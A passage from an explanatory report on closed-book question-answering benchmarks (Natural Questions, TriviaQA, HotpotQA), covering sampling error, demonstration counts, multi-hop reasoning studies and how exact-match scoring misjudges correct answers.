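About 95% of the time, the score will be within roughly two standard errors of what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For some of the question sets mentioned so far, this gives:

| Question set | Questions | Example score | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, sample used by Xu and colleagues | 500 | 30% | 2.0 | ± 4.0 |
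| TriviaQA, first questions only, used by Sun and colleagues | 1,024 | 50% | 1.6 | ± 3.1 |
| Open Natural Questions, test | 3,610 | 29% | 0.8 | ± 1.5 |
| HotpotQA, development | 7,405 | 25% | 0.5 | ± 1.0 |
| TriviaQA, unfiltered development | 11,313 | 70% | 0.4 | ± 0.8 |

The choice of demonstrations adds more variation. For UL2 on 1,024 TriviaQA questions, the standard error was 1.6 points and the standard deviation between sets of demonstrations was 0.7. If the two are independent, their combined effect is √(1.6² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.7 points, so at this size the choice of questions matters much more than the choice of demonstrations. With ten times as many questions, the standard error would fall to 0.5, and the demonstrations could become the larger source of uncertainty.

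If every question gets the same demonstrations, an unhelpful set affects the whole test. Drawing a new random set for each question, as in the GPT-3 tests, limits the effect of an unhelpful set to one question, and the effects of helpful and unhelpful sets largely cancel out over thousands of questions.

The standard error also depends on whether two scores come from the same questions. Chinchilla scored 31.5 on Natural Questions with five demonstrations and 35.5 with 64. If these were scores on two separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.1 points, and the gain of 4.0 would be nearly four times as large. But both runs used the same 3,610 questions, so a run of hard questions would have lowered both scores. What matters is how many answers changed. If a share *g* of the questions went from wrong to right and a share *l* went from right to wrong, then

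standard error of the difference = √((*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²) ÷ *n*)

If 10% of Chinchilla's answers went from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong, the standard error of the 4-point gain would be only 0.7 points. Reports rarely include these figures, but anyone with both sets of answers can count the changes.

The improvement on Natural Questions is therefore probably not due to chance, especially since the scores of all twelve models in the Llama 2 report moved in the same direction. On TriviaQA, most of the changes between 5 and 64 demonstrations are too small to be meaningful. For example, Chinchilla's score on the Wikipedia test set fell from 73.2 to 72.3, well within normal variation.

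Two drops on TriviaQA are harder to attribute to the choice of questions. Gopher lost 2.3 points on the same test set, and the smaller Falcon model lost 3.5 points on the Wikipedia development questions. These drops are about three and nearly five standard errors, even if we treat the runs as separate samples. An unlucky set of demonstrations might still explain them. Repeating the test with several sets of demonstrations would show whether using more of them hurts these models.

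### Comparing a 5-shot score with a 64-shot score

On Natural Questions, comparing a 5-shot score with a 64-shot score favors the model that had 64 demonstrations. Chinchilla beats LLaMA 13B by 3.4 points when both get five demonstrations and by 3.6 when both get 64. But Chinchilla's 5-shot score of 31.5 looks about as good as LLaMA 13B's 64-shot score of 31.9.

Comparing models given different numbers of demonstrations is safer when the model with fewer is already ahead. Chinchilla scores 31.5 with five demonstrations, while GPT-3 scores 29.9 with 64. The 1.6-point lead is small enough to be chance, but Chinchilla was at a disadvantage, and its lead grows to 5.6 points when it also gets 64 demonstrations.

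The best remedy is to find scores for the same number of demonstrations. The older reports often list several, sometimes in an appendix. If no matching scores are available, a rough correction based on the twelve models in the Llama 2 report is to add 2 to 7 points to the 5-shot score and check whether the models stay in the same order across that range. If one model scores 30 with five demonstrations and another scores 42 with 64, the first would probably score between 32 and 37 with 64, so the second is still ahead. If the first model had scored 38, its range would be 40 to 45, and the published scores could not show which was better.

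This correction comes from base models released in 2023 or earlier, and it may be too large for newer ones. A model trained on more question-and-answer text may need fewer examples to recognize the task, and one that follows instructions can be asked for a short answer. For such models, rerunning the test would be better.

No similar correction works for scores without demonstrations. The twelve models gained from 5.2 to 15.1 points on Natural Questions when given 5 demonstrations instead of none, so a zero-shot score is a poor predictor of the 5-shot score.

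On TriviaQA, the difference between using 5 and 64 demonstrations is usually small enough to ignore for large models, and much smaller than the difference between question sets.

The label "64-shot" can also refer to fine-tuning a model on 64 examples, which changes its parameters. *Atlas* uses the label this way for its own system, in a table that also lists a 64-shot score for Chinchilla, which received the examples only in its prompt. Atlas also retrieves documents, so the two systems differ in more than how they use the examples.

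Even when two models are given the same number of demonstrations, which one scores higher can depend on that number. With five, the larger Falcon model scored 33.5 on Natural Questions and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 32.8. With 64, Falcon scored 35.5 and Llama 2 scored 39.9. A tester who can run the models could use both 5 and 64 demonstrations, draw several random sets for each, and give every model the same sets. The averages would show how the models compare at each number, and the spread between sets would show how much to trust a small difference.

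## Single-hop and multi-hop when no passage is shown

Sun and colleagues tested models on all three benchmarks, treating Natural Questions and TriviaQA as single-hop tests and HotpotQA as a multi-hop test. These labels come from reading tests, where a hop usually meant moving from one passage to another. A closed-book model is given no passages, so the labels have to mean something else.

### What a hop can count

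A hop count can describe the structure of a question, the passages that hold its evidence, or the facts a model has to recall. These counts often differ.

Structure is the easiest to define. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, treat a fact as a relation *r* that leads from one entity *e* to another. The relation "singer" leads from the song "Superstition" to Stevie Wonder, and "mother" leads from Stevie Wonder to Lula. The phrase "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" applies the second relation to the result of the first, *r*₂(*r*₁(*e*₁)), so a question that asks who she is has two hops regardless of who answers it.

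The number of paragraphs a reader needs also depends on the documents. If one paragraph mentions both the song and the singer's mother, that paragraph is enough. Min and colleagues therefore describe multi-hop reasoning as a property of the question and the supplied evidence together.

The number of facts a model must recall depends on the model, so nobody can tell it from the question alone. A model that learned about the song and about Wonder's mother from separate texts would have to connect two facts, while one trained on a sentence that links the song directly to the mother could recall that link as a single fact.

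| Benchmark | Structure of the question | Passages with the evidence | Facts to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Not controlled | One, because of the annotation rule | Usually one, but nobody checked |
| TriviaQA | Often several clues | Not controlled | Often one, if a single clue is enough |
| HotpotQA | Usually two linked or compared facts | Usually two, by design | One or two, depending on the question and the model |

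Natural Questions is single-hop because Kwiatkowski and colleagues required each long answer to fit in one paragraph, table or list, whatever the structure of the question. Annotators marked "no answer" for a query about how many Indian states have an international border, but the same query would have been single-hop if the page had included a sentence with the total.

One block can also contain many facts, since some long answers are whole tables. A question about a table's largest entry may require comparing a dozen rows, and a closed-book model would need to have stored either the rows or the result.

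### Why two descriptions of TriviaQA can both be right

Joshi and colleagues examined 100 TriviaQA questions with their Wikipedia evidence and found that 40% required information from more than one sentence, compared with 35% for web documents. They counted this as an advantage over SQuAD, where such questions were less than a third as common. A year later, Yang and colleagues, who made HotpotQA, argued that most TriviaQA questions need only "a few nearby sentences in one single paragraph".

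The two teams were counting different things. A question can need several sentences that are all in the same paragraph, as in Joshi and colleagues' example, "Who starred in and directed the 1993 film A Bronx Tale?" The evidence is a headline about Robert De Niro's Broadway directing debut, followed by a sentence explaining that "the actor" starred in and directed the film. A reader needs both to identify the actor, but they are next to each other. Even if the other multi-sentence questions needed distant passages, 60% of the sample would need only one sentence, which is enough for "most".

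Neither description shows how many facts a closed-book model needs. For the *Bronx Tale* question, a model only has to recall that De Niro starred in and directed the film. The second sentence was needed because of how a journalist happened to write the article.

A question can also require knowledge that its evidence doesn't contain. One question asks for the female member of the pop duo Eurythmics, and the evidence is a single sentence naming Annie Lennox and David A. Stewart, so the reader has to know which of them is a woman. Joshi and colleagues found that 17% of the questions required outside knowledge or common sense like this.

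TriviaQA's documents were collected after its questions were written, so the number of sentences needed to answer a question can also depend on which documents the search found. Each question in the filtered version has about six documents, and one may give in a single sentence what another spreads over three. It is reasonable to guess that most TriviaQA questions are single-hop, but no annotator checked this as they did for Natural Questions.

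### Writing a passage from memory

Sun and colleagues had each closed-book model write its own passage to stand in for the missing one. They compare this to a student who can't immediately name the tenth decimal of π but can recite "3.14159 26535" and read off the 5. A textbook is likely to contain that string of digits but not a sentence about the tenth decimal. Similarly, it may be easier for a model to reproduce text like its training data than to answer a question directly.

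Their method, recite-and-answer, has three steps:

1. The prompt shows some questions, each followed by a passage that helps to answer it. The model then writes a passage for the test question.
2. The tester adds this passage to a prompt with ordinary question-and-answer demonstrations, and the model answers the test question.
3. The model repeats this with 20 randomly sampled passages, and the most frequent answer wins.

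For HotpotQA, the model writes two passages in a row, so the second can build on the first. For a question about where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office, the first passage can name the Oberoi Group and the second can give the city.

Sun and colleagues used the long answers from Natural Questions and their five handwritten TriviaQA passages as demonstration passages. For HotpotQA, they wrote two passages for each of four questions.

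The table gives exact-match scores for four models, including OPT from Meta. With chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, and the final answer is chosen by a vote over 20 samples. The direct method uses a single answer.

| Benchmark and method | Demonstrations | PaLM-62B | Codex | UL2-20B | OPT-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, direct | 5 | 25.76 | 31.45 | 10.16 | 14.97 |
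| Natural Questions, recitation | 5 | 28.70 | 35.84 | 14.16 | 17.84 |
| TriviaQA, direct | 5 | 65.38 | 81.84 | 48.73 | 45.90 |
| TriviaQA, recitation | 5 | 65.84 | 83.50 | 53.42 | 49.02 |
| HotpotQA, direct | 4 | 20.51 | 28.32 | 16.99 | 16.70 |
| HotpotQA, chain of thought | 4 | 23.73 | 34.38 | 17.68 | 16.89 |
| HotpotQA, recitation | 4 | 26.46 | 37.11 | 19.04 | 17.77 |

Recitation beat direct answering in every case, but the dataset where it helped most depended on the model. PaLM and Codex gained most on HotpotQA (6.0 and 8.8 points) and least on TriviaQA (0.5 and 1.7), while UL2 and OPT gained most on TriviaQA (4.7 and 3.1) and least on HotpotQA (2.1 and 1.1). Sun and colleagues suspect that trivia questions already contain enough context for a strong model, so a recited passage adds little. On HotpotQA, a weak model may seldom recite both passages correctly.

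The direct HotpotQA scores are low, and part of each probably comes from guessing. Random guesses on comparison questions are worth up to 10 points, by the estimate in the section on HotpotQA. If they were worth the full 10 on these 1,024 questions, about 7 of UL2's 17 points came from bridge questions. Bridge questions make up about 80% of the dataset, so UL2 would have answered about 9% of them. The same calculation gives 13% for PaLM and 23% for Codex.

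On Natural Questions, Codex scored nearly 3 points higher with passages it recited itself than with the top keyword-search result, while UL2 scored about 2 points lower with its own passages than with the search result. Both models did much better with the annotated passage, so the recited passages often lacked the right information.

### How different shot counts would hide the gain

PaLM also answered Natural Questions with 64 demonstrations:

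| PaLM-62B on Natural Questions | 5 | 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 25.76 | 28.98 |
| Recitation | 28.70 | 31.34 |
| Recitation after fine-tuning | 32.20 | 33.23 |

Recitation scored 2.9 points higher than direct answering with 5 demonstrations each, and 2.4 points higher with 64. Comparing the methods with unequal numbers of demonstrations is misleading. Recitation seems not to help if its 5-shot score (28.70) is compared with 64-shot direct answering (28.98), while comparing 64-shot recitation with 5-shot direct answering gives a gain of 5.6 points, about twice the real one.

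The scores in the last row come from a version of PaLM that Sun and colleagues fine-tuned to produce more varied passages. They labeled each Wikipedia paragraph with its section titles and position, such as the second paragraph under "Enforcement" in the article "Child support". The model samples several labels, discards duplicates, writes the most likely passage for each, and then answers using all the passages. Random sampling affects only the choice of topic, which should reduce invented facts. This model was trained for 10,000 extra steps on Wikipedia pages that Google had returned for users' queries, so its scores cannot be compared with those of a model that only received demonstrations.

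### What "64" counts in the recitation runs

For direct answering, the prompt contains 64 question-and-answer pairs. Recitation uses two kinds of demonstration, questions with passages and questions with answers, and Sun and colleagues do not specify which kind the 64 refers to.

The 64 examples are most likely questions with answers, without passages. The paper's two example passages for Natural Questions have 76 and 118 words. Sixty-four passages of that length would come to about 6,200 words, at least three times what fits in the 2,048-token window of GPT-3 or LLaMA. Sun and colleagues also say they used only five long answers as examples when creating training data for the fine-tuned model, to keep the comparison with both the 5-shot and 64-shot runs fair.

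If this reading is right, the "64-shot" run probably had five demonstrations of how to recite and 64 of how to answer. The improvement from 28.70 to 31.34 would then come from the answering step, since the model received the same help with reciting in both runs. The recitation run would also have used slightly more annotated material than the direct "64-shot" run, because someone had to mark or write the five passages.

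### Which questions the models answered

Sun and colleagues mention the limit of 1,024 questions only for TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which implies that they used all 3,610 test questions of Natural Questions. But the scores for two of the models suggest that those models were not tested on the full set.

If a model answers 1,024 questions, each is worth about 0.098 percentage points, so only about one in ten two-decimal scores is possible. UL2's 10.16 corresponds to 104 correct answers and Codex's 31.45 to 322. Their recitation scores correspond to 145 and 367. PaLM's 25.76 is not possible with 1,024 questions, since 263 correct answers would give 25.68 and 264 would give 25.78. None of PaLM's other scores in the direct and recitation rows is possible either.

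The paper's comparison of different kinds of passages on the first 1,024 validation questions supports this. Its scores for UL2 and Codex without a passage are the same as those in the main results.

PaLM may have answered all 3,610 questions, although no whole number of correct answers out of 3,610 gives its score of 31.34%. Direct answering and recitation can still be compared within each model if both methods used the same questions. Comparing PaLM with Codex on Natural Questions is less reliable, because a sample of 1,024 has a 95% margin of error of about ±3 points.

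### How much of the gain comes from voting

Recitation had 20 attempts at each question and direct answering had one, so some of the improvement may be due to the vote. Sun and colleagues' test with five random sets of TriviaQA demonstrations helps to separate the two. The figures are UL2's average scores, with the standard deviation between sets:

| Method | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 48.42 ± 0.71 | 53.85 ± 0.57 |
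| Recitation, 5 passages | 49.75 ± 0.50 | 54.78 ± 0.46 |
| Recitation, 20 passages | 52.68 ± 0.62 | 58.05 ± 0.58 |

Recitation was no more sensitive than direct answering to the choice of demonstrations. It gained only 1.3 points with five passages and another 2.9 with the next 15.

With a single passage, recitation was worse than answering directly. The analysis of individual attempts shows how often the passage contained the right answer and how often the model then gave it:

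| TriviaQA, share of attempts | UL2 | OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the passage, model correct | 33.60% | 30.06% |
| Answer in the passage, model wrong | 7.87% | 9.79% |
| Answer not in the passage, model correct | 12.10% | 12.57% |
| Answer not in the passage, model wrong | 46.44% | 47.58% |

Adding the two rows with correct answers gives 45.7% for UL2 and 42.6% for OPT. Both are about three points below the direct scores of 48.73 and 45.90. A randomly sampled passage often contains errors, and the vote is what makes up for them. (The most likely passage might be better than a random one, so this doesn't prove that a single recitation always hurts.)

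About a quarter of UL2's correct answers followed a passage that did not contain the answer. In those cases the model must have recalled or guessed the answer in the second step, with at most indirect help from the passage.

The same experiment suggests that a single closed-book score underestimates what a model can produce. UL2's vote was right for 53.4% of the questions. For another 19.8%, at least one of its 20 attempts was right but lost the vote. So UL2 produced the right answer at least once for 73% of the questions, compared with 49% when it answered directly. Some of these were surely lucky guesses, since the model had 20 attempts at each question.

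On HotpotQA, chain of thought had the same number of votes as recitation, so the comparison is fairer. Recitation led by 28 questions out of 1,024 for PaLM and Codex, 14 for UL2 and 9 for OPT. The standard error of each lead is roughly the square root of the number of questions that only one of the two methods got right. A lead of 28 is more than two standard errors only if there were fewer than 196 such questions, and a lead of 9 only if there were about 20 or fewer, so OPT's lead could easily be chance.

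### Passages that contradict the answers

Two of the four HotpotQA demonstrations have passages that lead to a different answer from the one given.

One demonstration asks which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*, and gives *Arthur's Magazine* as the answer. Its passages support *First for Women* instead, because Sun and colleagues wrote the first passage about a different magazine, *Arthur*, which was founded in 2002. The second passage dates *First for Women* to 1989. The chain-of-thought prompt for the same question has the correct date for *Arthur's Magazine*, 1844.

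Another question asks for the nationality of James Henry Miller's wife. The passages describe Miller's fifth wife, Hoki Tokuda, as Japanese, but the demonstration's answer is "American". The chain-of-thought prompt bases that answer on a different wife, June Miller. Both prompts seem to be about the novelist Henry Miller. The question is probably about the British folk singer Ewan MacColl, who was born James Henry Miller and married the American singer Peggy Seeger. If so, the chain-of-thought demonstration's answer is correct, but its reasoning is about the wrong man.

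PaLM and Codex still did better with these passages than with the chain-of-thought prompt. The passages and the answers are in separate prompts, so the models may never have processed a passage together with the answer it contradicts. The result also fits evidence from classification tasks that demonstrations help mainly by showing the expected form of the output.

The passages the models generated had similar problems. Sun and colleagues print four pairs of passages that UL2 wrote for the question of whether the bands Local H and For Against are both from the United States. These place Local H in San Diego, Los Angeles, Austin and Chicago, and For Against in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Nashville and New York. At most one city for each band can be right, but every pair supports the answer "yes". UL2 may have stored only the fact that both bands were American, which was enough for this question.

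Another example shows how the scoring can hide an improvement. The reference answer to a question about where a film director is based is "Greenwich Village, New York City". The direct answer was "New York City", and two of the three recitation samples in the paper gave "Greenwich Village". All of these fail exact match, and "Greenwich Village", though more specific, gets a lower F1 (0.57 against 0.75) because it shares only two of the reference's five words.

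### Signs of a two-step recall inside a model

To answer a HotpotQA bridge question directly, a model must find the bridge entity and use it without writing it down. Researchers call this latent multi-hop reasoning. Models often fail at it even when they can produce each fact separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits a 2023 study by Ofir Press and colleagues with naming this failure the compositionality gap.

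Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for the two steps inside LLaMA-2 models. They built 45,595 pairs of prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each pair has a two-hop prompt, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", and a one-hop prompt with the same answer, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

To detect the first step, they took the model's internal state *x* at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into probabilities for the next word, as the model normally does only in its last layer:

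recall score = log softmax(LayerNorm(*x*)*W*) for the first token of "Stevie Wonder"

Here *W* is the matrix that turns a state into a score for every token, after LayerNorm rescales the state. They then replaced the song with "Thriller", or "singer" with "plagiarist", and checked whether the score was higher for the original phrase. By chance this would happen half the time. In the smallest model it happened up to 71% of the time when they changed the song and 63% when they changed the relation, and larger models did better.

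To test for the second step, they altered the model's internal state to raise the recall score, then checked whether its predictions for the two-hop prompt moved closer to its predictions for the one-hop prompt. This happened in about 60% of cases, and larger models did no better than small ones.

Both steps worked in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. This is about what we would expect if the steps were independent, since 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones. The rate varied widely, and for up to 23% of question types both steps worked more than 80% of the time. The method measures changes inside the model and does not check whether it gives the right answer, so none of these figures is an accuracy.

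*MicroLens* (2026) gives a clearer example from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model represents "Texas" internally and then answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal "Texas" with "California" at the word "Dallas", the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model must therefore have used the state to find the capital, at least for this prompt.

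Gemma correctly answered 25 of 46 such questions about American cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. Most of its wrong answers gave the bridge entity instead of the final answer, such as "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes earlier studies in which models similarly identified the bridge entity but often did not use it in their later layers.

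### Excluding shortcuts

A right answer to a two-hop question does not prove that the model took two steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, a follow-up by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without working out the year, because that name often appears near Johansson's or because it is a common answer.

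They therefore removed questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text. On the remaining questions, results depended heavily on the kind of bridge. When the bridge was a country, the best models succeeded about 80% of the time in combining facts they could recall, but when it was a year, as in the Johansson example, they succeeded only about 5% of the time.

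*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter way to exclude shortcuts by inventing the facts. The researchers fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts that could not have been in their earlier training. The models could not combine two invented facts they had learned separately, but they did when the facts appeared together in training or in the prompt.

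Models could often combine an invented fact with a real one. After training on "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python", a model could usually name the creator of Kevin's favorite language. No text about Kevin could have mentioned Python's creator, so this is good evidence that models can reason in two steps. The failures with two invented facts are harder to interpret, because facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may be harder to use than facts learned in the original training.

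### Results from newer models

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, an experiment from January 2026, uses real facts but links them in unusual ways. Many of its questions use a number as the bridge, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Few texts would connect Tesla to that element, and always choosing the most common answer would score below 5%. The test also avoids phrases like "17th US president" because a model may treat that phrase as another name for Andrew Johnson, which would turn a two-hop question into a one-hop question.

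| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

"Filler" here means the numbers from 1 to 300, added after the question. They contain no information about the answer, but the model can do more computation while processing them. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

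The Gemini scores are less certain because there is a small chance that the model reasoned in text the tester did not receive. Google doesn't let users turn off that model's written reasoning, so the tester wrote the beginning of the model's reply and marked any response with visible reasoning as wrong.

Some of the errors must come from missing facts. When the test used better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) controlled for missing facts by first asking each model about every fact separately. They kept a chain of facts, such as the director of *Jaws* and that person's birth year, only if the model knew every fact in it. They also removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbors in the chain.

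With their written reasoning turned off, three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions. None scored above 12% on questions with four or more hops. Each model received only chains of facts it could recall, so the models did not all answer the same questions, and a model that can recall more facts may have received more obscure ones.

The same models answered 100% of the two-hop questions when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues replaced the real names with invented ones, so that the models could not use memory, and added 16 irrelevant chains. The models could therefore combine two facts without writing anything down, but they were much less reliable when they also had to recall the facts.

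Smaller models can fail two-step questions even when the input contains the facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, almost always recalled a person's birth year from a short input. When the question required an extra step through another person, most did little better than guess, and the best reached about 50%. Latent two-step reasoning seems to appear late in a model's development, which may also explain why GPT-4 did so much worse than later models.

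### Facts side by side and facts in a chain

Recalling two facts is much easier if neither depends on the other. The January 2026 experiment also asked models to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of these questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. Naming an element from its atomic number is easy on its own, so most of the drop probably comes from having to use one result to look up the next.

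HotpotQA contains both comparison and bridge questions. A model can answer a comparison question, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, by recalling the two birth dates independently. For a bridge question, such as when Radiohead's singer was born, it has to identify Thom Yorke first. We should therefore expect closed-book models to do better on comparison questions, even without lucky guesses.

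Writing down the intermediate result turns a multi-hop question into a series of one-hop questions. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why this helps. Transformers are the type of network behind these language models, and the paper proves a minimum size for a simplified transformer to answer multi-hop questions directly. A network that can write out the intermediate steps needs only about as much capacity as it would for one-hop questions.

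A closed-book HotpotQA score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model could reason in writing before answering. Codex scored 28.32 with direct answers and 34.38 with chain of thought, using the same four demonstration questions, although voting may account for part of the difference. The gap is probably larger for current models that reason at length by default. Two testers could both report "closed-book, 4-shot" results even if only one allowed written reasoning.

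## How answers are marked right or wrong

A program marks the model's final answer right or wrong. Under exact match, even a correct answer is marked right only if its wording matches an entry in the benchmark's answer key. The three benchmarks have very different keys, so the same answer can be marked right on one and wrong on another.

### Three kinds of answer key

One question in Natural Questions is "who plays red on orange is new black", and the answer in the key is "kate mulgrew". In the test by Roberts and colleagues, T5 answered "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew", the actress's full name, and got no credit. If all three benchmarks contained this question, the results would be:

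| Benchmark | What the key contains | Exact match for the full name |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | The answer and its Wikipedia aliases | Correct if the aliases include the full name |
| Open Natural Questions | Short answers from up to five annotators | Wrong, because no annotator selected the full name |
| HotpotQA | One string | Wrong, if the string is "Kate Mulgrew" |

F1 would give T5 a third of a mark against "Kate Mulgrew", since the two names have only the surname in common.

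*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compares word matching with human marking for five question-answering systems. On Natural Questions, the systems scored 5 to 20 points higher under human marking, 13 on average. On TriviaQA, the difference was at most 5 points and averaged 2. Human marking also moved the last-place system up to third on Natural Questions, but did not change the order on TriviaQA. The difference is probably smaller on TriviaQA partly because of aliases, though quiz questions also tend to ask for a single, clearly named thing.

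The aliases in TriviaQA's answer key help less with answers that are not names, because numbers and ordinary phrases seldom have alternative Wikipedia titles. The answer about the first and last entries in Samuel Pepys's diaries is one example.

HotpotQA's single string is the strictest key of the three. It matters less for comparison questions, where a model can usually copy the answer.

### Correct answers marked wrong

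To find out how often exact match rejects a good answer, Roberts and colleagues read 150 of T5's Natural Questions answers that the program had marked wrong:

| Finding | Share | Question | Key | T5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really wrong | 62.0% | What does the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkle from his torch? | "warmth" or "little warmth" | "confetti" |
| Different phrasing | 13.3% | Who plays Red on *Orange Is the New Black*? | "kate mulgrew" | "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew" |
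| Correct answer missing from the key | 13.3% | Where does the US launch space shuttles from? | "florida" | "kennedy lc39b" |
| Unanswerable without context | 11.3% | Who is the Northern Ireland secretary? | "karen bradley" | "james brokenshire" |

Brokenshire held the office immediately before Bradley, so T5's answer was right until January 2018.

Roberts and colleagues then estimated that the score would have been 57.8% if the program had accepted all the correct answers and the test had left out the unanswerable questions. The same calculation gives about 56% when it starts from the 34.8% in the final version of their paper, so they probably used a slightly higher score from the first version. The estimate is also uncertain by about five points either way, because it depends on only 150 answers. Even so, exact match had understated the score by roughly 20 points.

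Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) showed in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* that the error does not affect every system equally, which makes a 20-point error matter more. They took 301 random questions from the open Natural Questions test set and collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems. Ten of the systems searched Wikipedia. The other two were closed-book runs of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, one with no demonstrations and one with 64.

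Two of the researchers judged every answer without knowing which system had produced it, and they could use a search engine to check. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third person settled those. Results for six of the systems were:

| System | Exact match | Human marking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no demonstrations | 12.6 | 71.4 | 58.8 |
| InstructGPT, 64 demonstrations | 33.9 | 75.8 | 41.9 |
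| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 | 12.9 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 73.1 | 22.3 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 71.4 | 18.6 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 | 19.9 |

InstructGPT with 64 demonstrations rose from eleventh place to first. Its lead over the next systems is only eight questions out of 301 and could easily be chance, but the marking clearly caused its 20-point deficit under exact match.

The first two rows show that 64 demonstrations raised InstructGPT's score by 21.3 points under exact match but by only 4.4 under human marking. For this model, most of the apparent gain came from giving answers in the expected form. Base models may be different, since they need demonstrations to recognize the task.

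Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. About half had the same meaning as the reference answer, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 21% answered questions that ask for a list or have many possible answers, such as one asking for an example of a government monopoly. In 15%, the level of detail differed, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". The remaining 14% involved ambiguous questions or mistakes in the reference answers. For example, the reference answer for the largest ethnic group in Mexico is "K'iche", but the researchers considered "Mestizos" correct.

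### Questions with more than one right answer

Better word matching cannot help when a question has several meanings. *AmbigQA* (Min et al., 2020) found about half of the Natural Questions ambiguous and lists the plausible interpretations of each question. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) instead ties answers to a particular time or place. For example, "what is the corporate tax rate in great britain" needs a date. So does "when does the next episode of izombie air", for which Kamalloo and colleagues found that both February 26 and May 7, 2018 could be correct.

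Outdated reference answers cause more marking errors as a benchmark ages. A model trained on recent text may be marked wrong for naming the current secretary of state for Northern Ireland, while an older model is marked right for giving an outdated name.

Newer benchmarks try to prevent this by asking more precise questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI test with 4,326 short factual questions. Its writers had to ask which city or which company Barack and Michelle Obama met in, not just where they met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would then be correct. They also had to choose facts that do not change, so a question about a television character's partner had to specify the season. Closed-book questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) must likewise ask either about unchanging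 facts or about a stated time.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that writes questions from authoritative sources, then revises or discards the ambiguous ones. For example, the program changed a question about which case addressed a point of contract law to ask which Privy Council case did so in 2020.

Even a precise question can have more than one answer if sources disagree. Wei and colleagues found that Wikipedia and history.com give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. SimpleQA's writers tried to avoid such questions, but Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected them on purpose in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. Their benchmark, *ElephantBench*, has 1,094 closed-book questions, each with at least two answers that reputable sources support.

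The process started with web documents that a standard quality filter had rejected, chosen because they contain many obscure facts. A language model looked for pairs of documents that gave incompatible accounts of the same fact. Another model searched the web for independent support for each account, and human reviewers checked the results. The process kept 1,094 of 8,254 candidate questions.

The prompt tells the model to give every value it remembers if reputable sources disagree. An answer that includes all the accounts is complete, and one that includes only some of them is partial. An answer with none of them, or with a wrong value, fails. The best three of the 32 models tested were:

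| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |

Kimi-K3 would score about 98% if giving any one of the accepted accounts were enough. A conventional answer key, with one answer per question, would hide this and might mark a model wrong for giving the other account. For 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave all the accounts.

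Models more often gave both accounts when the less common one appeared in more documents. Written reasoning usually helped larger models, raising GPT-5.6-Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points, but it could also lead a model to give only one account. A small Qwen model gave both 1817 and 1818 as possible birth years for Frederick Douglass with reasoning turned off, but only 1818 with it on.

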